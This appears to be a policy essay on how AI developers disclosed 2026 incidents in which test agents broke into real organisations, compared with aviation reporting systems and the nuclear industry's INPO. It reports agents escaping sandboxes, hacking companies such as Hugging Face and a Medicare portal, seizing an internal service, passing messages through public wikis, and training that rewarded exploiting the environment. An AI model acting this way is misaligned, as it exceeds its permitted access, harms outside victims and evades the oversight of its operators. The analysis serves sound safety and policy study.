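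Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), after The Information had reported it in an article by Mann. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. The statement didn't name the company that Muse Spark had broken into.

Google decided not to disclose its three cases publicly. It heard about them at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them on 18 September because the Wall Street Journal had the story. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reported that Google had told the affected companies and that, according to a spokesperson, it had also notified authorities. Google's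 reasons for not going public, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, were that the break-ins did no harm and that Gemini stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

Those are decent reasons for not alarming the public but poor ones for not telling other developers. Anthropic had reported that its oldest model carried on after recognising that a target was real, while its newest one stopped, but warned that three incidents were too few to draw conclusions from. Google had three more examples of a model stopping, and anyone trying to train models to stop would have wanted to know about them.

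OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a public address for security tips. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

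The Australian government caused some of the delay too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that nobody read the email for almost 36 hours and that the prime minister's office was not told for nine days. Officials worried that OpenAI would publish before the government was ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A victim can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet, so it will sometimes go along with a developer that wants to delay disclosure.

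### The investigations of the Hugging Face attack

Rival developers can't do much with a bare admission, and at first OpenAI offered little more than that. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete, but gave no date. Hugging Face released its own technical timeline on 27 July. Two days later OpenAI added an update to its original statement, which Forlini (2026) compared with Hugging Face's timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

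The full report came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI first admitted its role. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which had examined how the agents behaved, published their own findings the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, but the report is far more useful than anything Amazon has published about Kiro. OpenAI lists the warnings that its staff missed:

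- In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't have, and saw agents leaving one another messages.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a cyber security test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, shut it down, made some fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July.
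- On 8 July the agents began using another route to the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Safety engineers at other developers can act on both findings, for instance by changing who has the authority to stop a test or checking whether their own training rewards the same behaviour.

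Within days of the attack becoming public, OpenAI had promised a report, so outside pressure may have affected the report's speed and detail more than the decision to write it. But this was also the case in which the victim had already published a great deal, so a thin or misleading account would have been easy to check.

### One testing firm, four developers

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases and in OpenAI's website case. The developers had intended the tests to run without internet access, but a faulty set-up left the connection open. Irregular later confirmed that these cases were all part of the same issue. Constantin argues that they therefore mostly show a problem with managing a supplier, whereas the press had covered them as four developers separately losing control of their models. The Hugging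 Face attack and the Medicare break-in were OpenAI's alone.

The dates in July show how useful one company's disclosure can be to the others. OpenAI went public about Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic began its review two days later and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about the website on 29 July, and Google and Meta heard at about the same time. Within roughly eight days, an announcement about one attack had helped uncover break-ins by agents from three other developers and another by OpenAI's. Irregular was also investigating and might have found the fault anyway, but neither company had known about it before Anthropic's review. Irregular acted somewhat like a trusted intermediary, because it worked for all four developers and had its own reasons to warn them.

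Anthropic says it started looking because of OpenAI's public statement. Its account doesn't mention a private warning through the Forum, although the Forum's channel is more or less meant for such warnings.

In April, Anthropic did not yet know about its first break-in, so it had nothing to share, and better incentives for sharing would not have helped. Better monitoring of tests might have. If Anthropic had spotted the break-in then and told Irregular, the firm could have closed the connection before the May tests, and Meta, Google and OpenAI might each have had one fewer incident to explain.

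Someone at OpenAI did notice its warning signs. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that agents under test were getting online, the warning would have come too late to prevent the break-ins in April and most or all of those in May. But it could have led Anthropic to search its records about eight weeks sooner, and the affected organisations would have heard sooner too. The lesson didn't spread even within OpenAI, because the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of what had been noticed, three weeks before the Medicare break-in and six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

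Even a public warning may not be enough to prevent similar incidents. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber security tests with internet access deliberately switched on. It recorded 19 actions in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. The institute specialises in this kind of testing, yet it went ahead while the Hugging Face attack was widely reported in the news. This may be partly because OpenAI had published few details by then.

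### What disclosure cost and earned

OpenAI faced the most serious consequences of the four developers. On 31 July, a group of watchdog organisations asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). After the Medicare announcement, Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and began considering whether the break-in had violated Australian law. Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI also says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for similar incidents.

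Much of the anger in Australia was about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken until September to notify anyone, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned to inform people early, even with partial information. This suggests that prompt disclosure would have harmed OpenAI less than late disclosure did. According to press reports that an Australian official quoted, OpenAI had by mid-September given itself six business days to publish an incident that was "ready for disclosure" and twelve to publish one that needed a minor investigation. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it could meet those deadlines and still disclose incidents late.

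Kwon also agreed that the Medicare break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. So OpenAI might have avoided the taskforce, the hearing and the apology by saying nothing. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed this. It is fair to criticise a company for disclosing an incident late, but if companies that never disclose escape criticism, only those that came forward are criticised.

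The rewards for disclosure were smaller. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its account, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Anthropic's post then listed how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had found its incidents itself, for example, and its models had got online through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. These distinctions are fair, but they also show the risk of disclosing first, since a rival can use the disclosure to make itself look better.

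There is little sign that customers cared. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent on the previous three months. He considers that slow for Anthropic and thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI, but he attributes this to the models, data retention problems and stronger competition. If customers had been punishing developers for break-ins, OpenAI should have suffered most. A single quarter's figures can't settle the question, partly because customers had only just heard about the incidents and few could have switched to a large developer that hadn't had one.

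Investors are another audience. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, appeared in October 2026, and Mowshowitz's article examines it closely. He thinks Anthropic treats most problems with controlling its models as ordinary business matters and plays down the danger because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. None of his ten main takeaways concerns the break-ins, which suggests that they don't stand out in the document. If so, the prospectus differs considerably from the July post, in which Anthropic explained model by model what had gone wrong. Mowshowitz is a critic with strong views on AI risk, and a more typical investor might find the same pages alarming enough.

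Keeping quiet about safety incidents may soon become riskier for AI developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Democrats, who won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose such incidents.

### Did developers only disclose what was about to come out?

In four of the six cases, the victim or the press spoke publicly before the developer did. OpenAI's website case also fits the cynical view fairly well, because by August too many people knew about Irregular's faulty set-up for OpenAI to count on keeping the case secret.

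Anthropic's disclosure is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because Anthropic searched for the incidents and told organisations that had noticed nothing. It published three days after telling the victims, perhaps to get its own version out before any of them went to a journalist. Self-interest could also explain the search and the notifications if, after the Hugging Face attack, every developer expected questions about its own tests and Anthropic wanted to have its answers ready. In that case, OpenAI's disclosure would still have made Anthropic more open.

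Google's case counts against the idea that developers benefit from openness. By 5 August, three of its competitors had admitted to the same problem at the same testing firm. Google could have disclosed its own case then, when it would have looked like one more of the same, and a more favourable one because Gemini had stopped by itself. Instead, Google kept quiet for another six weeks. The penalty seems to have been small when the story came out. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of these incidents, joked that Gemini had finally caught up with the others. He also pointed out that Google had known since July, but the coverage would do little to deter a company from staying silent next time.

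In the repeated game, a developer shares incidents when it expects hidden ones to come out. That fits these cases better than a general reward for candour does. Several companies and their victims knew about the Irregular break-ins, which made discovery likely, and three of the four developers disclosed them within about a week of finding out. Reputation also seems to have affected how fully OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack once it had drawn wide attention. It had much less effect on incidents that a developer thought it could handle privately.

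Voluntary disclosures can still omit embarrassing details. In October, Anthropic published a post about its agents' activity on outside websites but did not name the sites. The New York Times then learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

### Why the known cases can't show how many stayed hidden

The tables include only cases that became public, so they can't show what share of break-ins does. Six known cases would imply about seven in total if nine in ten became public, or about sixty if only one in ten did. The dates and the companies' statements don't show which is more likely. The count of six also depends on the definition of a case, since Irregular calls its clients' cases a single issue, while Anthropic counts its share of them as three incidents in six test runs.

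The true number appears to be well above six. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, many more than the public accounts name, although some may have been trivial. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages, in May. Three of those researchers had recently helped expose agents using public wikis to pass messages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found OpenAI's agents there too.

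The Medicare portal and Anthropic's cases both show that victims can't be relied on to notice break-ins, so finding them is left to the developers. A developer that doesn't search its old test records can stay silent without hiding anything it knows. Anthropic urged other companies to do similar reviews, but each company decides whether to do one and how far back to look. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that its review goes back to November 2025.

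## Airlines: protection from punishment for those who report

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

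The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. The industry now has three main ways to share incident data, and each protects different people.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Any individual | An airline's employees | Airlines and other operators |
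| Who holds the data | NASA, the US space agency | The airline | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation |
| What contributors get | A waiver of some FAA penalties | Limits on FAA penalties and on discipline by the airline | A comparison with the industry average |
| Who sees the results | Anyone, once NASA has removed names | The airline, the union and the FAA | Members and a small number of officials |

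### A report to NASA, step by step

A pilot who drifts below the assigned altitude can report it to NASA, online or on paper, without asking the airline. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators can also file reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the reports go to NASA because the FAA realised people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. NASA can't fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA provides most of the funding and promises leniency.

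NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens next:

1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They pass crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. These reports keep the names in.
2. If the report describes a hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
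3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything confusing.
4. NASA sends back the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, for instance from a controller. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the case meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it.

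The FAA also promises not to use the reports themselves as evidence, except where they concern crimes or accidents. So a pilot loses only a few minutes by reporting a mistake nobody else noticed, and will probably keep the licence if somebody did notice it. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, by contrast, the company decides whether to share.

NASA received 9,881 reports in April 2026, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots and only 281 from mechanics, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). It received an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, up from about 400 when the system began. NASA doesn't verify the reports and can't order anyone to act on them, but some fixes can easily be traced to them. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots wouldn't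 mistake disused pavement for a taxiway.

### What airlines and unions agreed

An airline can also punish a pilot for a mistake, and NASA's receipt doesn't protect against that. Under ASAP, the airline, the employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement on how to treat people who report. A committee with one member from each decides whether to accept a report and how to respond to it.

*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes the protections for those who reported at the time. If the report was the only evidence of an event, the FAA closed the case without action and the airline couldn't use the report to discipline anyone. If others already knew about the event, the FAA could issue a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline could then require more training,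 but still couldn't use the report as grounds for discipline.

The parties disagreed about what counted as punishment. Delta's pilots left the programme in December 2006, partly because the airline gave extra flying tests to pilots who had reported, and did not return until January 2009. Pilots at American Airlines, US Airways and Comair also withdrew over how their airlines treated people who reported. A union that can withdraw its members has some power over management, because the airline would lose their reports.

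The auditors also worried about too much leniency. In January 2006, an engine killed a mechanic in El Paso while two pilots were running it so that he could find an oil leak. The pilots asked within 24 hours for ASAP to cover the accident, and the committee agreed. The committee's FAA member had once flown for the same airline. The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, as NASA does from its program, because investigators learn about accidents anyway. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview. The auditors have the better argument, since the purpose of forgiving people is to learn about events that would otherwise stay hidden.

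Collecting reports didn't guarantee that an airline fixed anything. One airline's employees filed 310 reports in a quarter, and the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements. At another, pilots kept missing checklist items for two quarters after the airline identified this as its most serious problem.

### Pooling data without exposing an airline to its rivals

Airlines began pooling these reports through ASIAS in 2007, along with data from flight recorders. They remove the names of crews and companies before MITRE receives anything. Each airline still owns its data, and no other participant can access it directly, according to ASIAS. An airline can compare its own record with an average for the others. Paul Morell, then head of safety at US Airways, said in *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013) that if he found a problem at one airport, he could ask, "am I the only one that has that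 problem?"

A board of airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies controls how anyone uses the data. Even crash investigators need its approval to publish what they find in it, and their agreement with ASIAS forbids using confidential data to measure an individual contributor's safety. In Rosenkrans's example, if a jet overran a runway because its crew deployed the spoilers late, the NTSB couldn't use the pooled data to compare that crew with the industry norm. If ice had blocked a fuel system instead, the NTSB probably could publish a comparison across airlines, because the comparison would be about how a system works.

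MITRE is a trusted intermediary with no commercial interest in the results. The FAA pays for the programme, but keeps most of its own inspectors away from the confidential data. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) counted about 70 FAA accounts with access. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew about the system, 74 per cent said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. A DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) follow-up found that inspectors still couldn't see those trends. Airlines might share less if inspectors could see the data, but without it an inspector may not know that other airlines have had trouble with the same aircraft.

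Participation grew quickly. ASIAS began with seven airlines by its own count, or 11 according to the 2013 audit. By 2013 it had 44, which flew 95 per cent of US airline operations, and by September 2020 it had 41, which covered 99 per cent. More than 220 operators have now signed, including business jet and helicopter operators. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, members also benefit by being among the first to receive the analyses.

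In the repeated game, pooling works mainly by lowering k, the loss from sharing. If anonymity cut k from 6 to 0.5, sharing would last if at least one in about 170 hidden incidents came to light, instead of one in six. An average is less useful to a rival than a full account, but even if the benefit b fell from 10 to 5, one in about 80 would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they may help explain why ASIAS can work without fining airlines that withhold information.

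### Did sharing make flying safer?

Supporters of aviation's approach like to cite an 83 per cent fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, and the following year government and industry founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which aimed to cut fatal accidents by 80 per cent. In autumn 2007, CAST reported an 83 per cent fall in the fatal accident rate. MITRE (2021) gives the same percentage for the fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008.

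ASIAS can't have caused this, because it was only starting in autumn 2007. NASA's system had been running for about twenty years before CAST began, so it can't easily explain a sudden improvement either. CAST originally studied past accidents to work out what would have prevented them, which requires good crash investigations but not necessarily confidential reports. MITRE credits newer aircraft, better air traffic technology and regulation as well as CAST. Fatal crashes are also rare enough that a single large one can change the rate a lot.

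Confidential data seems to have played a modest part in the years that followed. CAST identified 76 safety measures between 2007 and the 2013 audit, and only five of those it put into practice came from confidential ASIAS data. Some of the five dealt with false or unnecessary terrain warnings, which ASIAS had studied in Northern California. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident to prompt them. In 2022, after a decade of work on collision risk near Denver, analysts helped get the approach to one of two parallel runways angled away from the other.

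These cases show that pooled data can reveal hazards, but not how many crashes it prevented, a number NASA calls "unknowable". The strongest argument for sharing is still the TWA case, in which the pilots never received the warning.

### Missing reports and reports filed for protection

Nobody knows how many incidents pilots don't report. MITRE says the weaknesses of ASAP data include the bias of voluntary reporting and how rarely people report high-risk events. It therefore treats the reports as hints of possible risk and checks them against data that doesn't depend on voluntary reporting. Flight recorders provide a partial check because they record a steep descent whether or not the pilot reports it. But in 2013 ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41 per cent of airline operations.

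A drop in reports is hard to interpret for the same reason. When ASAP reports from charter and business operators fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs their programme, suggested that flying might have become safer or that fewer employees were taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought lower participation was more likely because NASA was still receiving plenty of reports. ACSF (2026) now says its data can show where risk is concentrated but can't measure how much the risk has changed.

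AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, written for pilots, says people often file to get the waiver. A self-interested report can still describe a real hazard, but this motive may skew the data, because a pilot has most reason to file when somebody else has probably noticed the incident. Altitude deviations and close encounters with other aircraft make up about 32 per cent of the foundation's reports. Both tend to show up on a controller's screen, which may explain their share, though they may simply be common.

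### Which of these conditions AI developers share

A waiver is valuable to a pilot because the FAA can suspend the pilot's licence. No US agency licenses AI engineers, so there is no comparable penalty to waive. AI companies worry more about lawsuits and lost customers, and a regulator can't waive other people's right to sue or stop customers from leaving. Companies would need separate legal protection against the lawsuits.

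Airlines also fly many of the same aircraft into the same airports, so one airline's lesson often applies to another. After a Colgan Air plane stalled and crashed in 2009, the NTSB said the company might have benefited from other airlines' data on that aircraft. AI developers build different models and keep the details secret, but they share some suppliers and methods. The faulty set-up at Irregular, for example, affected four developers. Lessons about test environments and permissions should therefore transfer better than lessons about how a particular model behaves.

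Averages would also hide less about individual AI developers than about individual airlines. An airline can learn little about any other from an average across 41 airlines, but a developer that knows its own figure could learn a lot about its rivals from an average across four developers.

An airline can't hide a crash, and a bad crash can make passengers nervous about flying with any airline. The crashes of 1996 led to a White House commission as well as CAST. The closest equivalent in AI was the attack on Hugging Face, but the other break-ins of 2026 were far less visible and customers hardly seemed to react, so the AI industry has felt much less shared pressure.

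Unions are probably the hardest condition to reproduce. An engineer who gave a coding agent too much power has more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so ASAP is a closer model than NASA's waiver. No leading AI developer appears to have a comparable agreement with a union. A developer could promise not to punish staff who report, but it could withdraw that promise without anyone else's agreement. Engineers who responded by individually refusing to report would have much less leverage than Delta's pilots did.

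## Nuclear plants: peer ratings, insurance and pressure among chief executives

Pilots report their own mistakes because the FAA and their airlines promise leniency. US nuclear operators rely less on self-reporting. Inspectors employed by the industry as a whole visit and grade every plant, and the chief executives then meet to hear which plants did badly.

The system dates from March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying regulations wasn't enough to make a plant safe, and that the industry should set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They also hoped to avoid stricter rules from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy that reviewed safety in the industry.

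The main study of INPO's first 15 years is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which StoneTurn summarises. INPO didn't help Rees, who got its papers from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that has to answer freedom of information requests. His title describes the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when each company's future depended on every other company avoiding an accident.

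### Inspections, ratings and warnings

In 1991, INPO was inspecting each plant about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. INPO's teams include staff from other utilities. They judge the plant against standards higher than the legal minimum, tell the chief executive what they found and give an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO has no legal authority over the utilities.

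The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on embarrassment. At an annual meeting of the industry's top executives, it announces which plants did well and which did badly. Attendance is compulsory, and the executives responsible for poor plants have to explain to their peers what went wrong and how they will fix it, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew how his company's two reactors were doing but was less sure about some of its coal plants. He said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

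The chief executives also oversee INPO. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities. Rees found that the board rarely overruled the staff, though answering to utility executives could easily have made INPO timid.

INPO also keeps a shared record of operating events. Its analysts screen events at each plant and warn the others if the same thing could happen to them. In February 1990, for example, it told utilities about problems with a type of relief valve at several plants. Utilities can't easily keep serious events out of this record, because the law requires them to report those events to the NRC, which publishes the reports. INPO adds an analysis of the causes, which it keeps private.

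Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities sponsor, covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity. It receives INPO's evaluation reports and can charge more for a badly rated plant, although GAO gives no figure for the effect on premiums. At least one utility had to agree to the insurer receiving its reports as a condition of cover. A company that wants insurance therefore can't show the insurer only its good reports. Because the utilities pay into a common insurer, they have some financial interest in how well the others run their plants.

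### The argument over secrecy

INPO officials told GAO that publishing the evaluations would make staff less candid with inspectors. They also expected utilities to become defensive and aim only for what the rules required. INPO fought the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its documents private, and won in 1993.

Some of the industry's own leaders disagreed with keeping the ratings secret. In 1985 a review commissioned by the utilities recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. The industry accepted the review's other recommendations but rejected this one. StoneTurn argues that INPO will never have its full power over the utilities without publication. The need for candour is a good reason to protect what employees tell an inspector, but a much weaker reason to hide a plant's final rating, which is a single number. However, a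 utility that expected publication might fight harder over its rating.

Secrecy also reduced what the public learned from the regulator. Over two years the NRC dropped about 12 of its own public warnings because INPO had already alerted the utilities in private. The NRC issued about 90 a year, so it dropped roughly one in 16. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless of what INPO had sent out.

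US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. Utility officials give INPO much of the credit, but running time measures output rather than safety, and many other things changed as well. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's policy organisation, NEI, credits the regulator and the utilities' own culture as well as INPO. Jeff Place of INPO says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' staff deserve most of the credit.

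### How INPO lost patience with Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its dealings with INPO would normally have stayed confidential, but in January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin, one of the company's top executives, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin 1988).

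In December 1984, INPO's inspectors had found that the plant was getting worse. They reported that managers and supervisors wouldn't confront poor work, partly because they expected head office to overrule them. INPO brought the next inspection forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". The inspectors had listed 431 shortfalls, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. Everett's managers reacted so defensively at the meeting about the results that INPO sent him a special letter about it.

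In March 1986, operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The industry had shared records of similar mistakes at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric hadn't trained its operators on them. Pate went to Philadelphia to complain in person. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met Everett privately in November. INPO's inspectors had returned in October and raised the plant's rating to a 4 after seeing some improvement.

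Late that year the company put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told company investigators about an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and about video games and rubber-band fights. INPO had raised the plant's rating only five months before the shutdown.

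Even then, senior management blamed the plant. Operators and plant managers lost their jobs or faced other penalties, but nobody at head office seemed to. INPO inspected again in September and gave Peach Bottom another 5. At the meeting to discuss the findings, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. The company also refused at first to let INPO read the witness interviews, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

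In his letter to the board, which bypassed Everett, Pate blamed the corporate leadership and warned that moving the same managers into new posts was unlikely to help. He also asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the most senior officials at the NRC. In a covering letter dated 29 January, Austin wrote that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues, but also that the chief executive and other senior managers accepted full responsibility. By September Joseph Paquette was chief executive, according to a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988). NRC (1988) correspondence from that month refers to the agency's decision to fine the company and some of its employees.

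Rees describes how INPO got Peach Bottom's managers replaced, and the timing supports his account. But INPO had pressed the company in private for three years with little effect. By the time Pate wrote to the board, the plant had produced no electricity for nine months and couldn't restart without the NRC's approval. The shutdown made it much harder for the board to leave things as they were, and INPO probably influenced which changes it made.

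### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* explains that only a thin stainless steel lining, which wasn't designed for that, was still holding back the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this near miss the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

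Davis-Besse had looked much better than Peach Bottom, and the NRC had placed the plant in its top performance category shortly before the discovery. Staff had recorded acid deposits on the lid in 1996. If INPO kept to the pace GAO described in 1991, its inspectors would have visited about four times between then and 2002.

According to NIRS, a campaign group, inspections had found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid at every other US plant of the same kind as Davis-Besse. The NRC prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001 so that its owner, FirstEnergy, could check the nozzles. FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. According to StoneTurn, the NRC's inspector general later concluded that the cost of a shutdown could influence the agency's headquarters staff.

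FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, investigated why its staff had missed the damage, using more than 120 interviews and about 700 documents. *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), FENOC's slides on the investigation, includes a timeline of clues. In 1999, rust was clogging the filters on the radiation monitors. Staff brought in four extra filters to remove it, but didn't consider that it might be coming from the reactor lid. The investigators found that the plant had an adequate process for circulating technical information, but that staff had failed to apply what the industry already knew about boric acid. Like Peach Bottom with the control rods, Davis-Besse had received the lesson but hadn't used it.

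The first root cause on FENOC's list was a focus on production, combined with doing the minimum that regulations required. Its "other key observations" included "Monetary incentive program rewards production more than safety at senior levels." The company said it would realign the incentives. This looks like Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, because a board can easily measure the electricity a plant sells but not the damage nobody has looked for. It is only modest evidence about pay, though, because the slides give no bonus figures and the investigators didn't count the incentive scheme among the root causes.

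Later in 2002, INPO sent the other utilities a confidential report warning that others in the industry might also be putting production ahead of safety. It became public when somebody leaked it to the New York Times, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The heaviest penalties came from the government. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports a further $28 million fine and three indictments in a case about misleading the regulator.

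### The chemical industry's version without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other risks. At first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the programme had no real penalty for those that didn't.

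*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the government's register of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

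Members might have struggled to cut pollution even if they hadn't joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to rule this out in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They predicted each company's chance of joining partly from the characteristics of other companies, which shouldn't directly affect how much its own plants pollute. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years' progress.

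By contrast, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. The results may differ because an explosion is visible and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas few people notice when one plant's emissions fall more slowly than another's. If so, AI developers that made a similar promise might work harder at preventing public disasters than at sharing information about near misses.

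The trade association began requiring members to get independent certification in the mid-2000s. Both pollution studies use data from before then, so they can't show whether certification helped. Also, certifiers check a company's management system, which can look sound on paper while the company's emissions stay the same.

### Could AI developers put the same pressure on one another?

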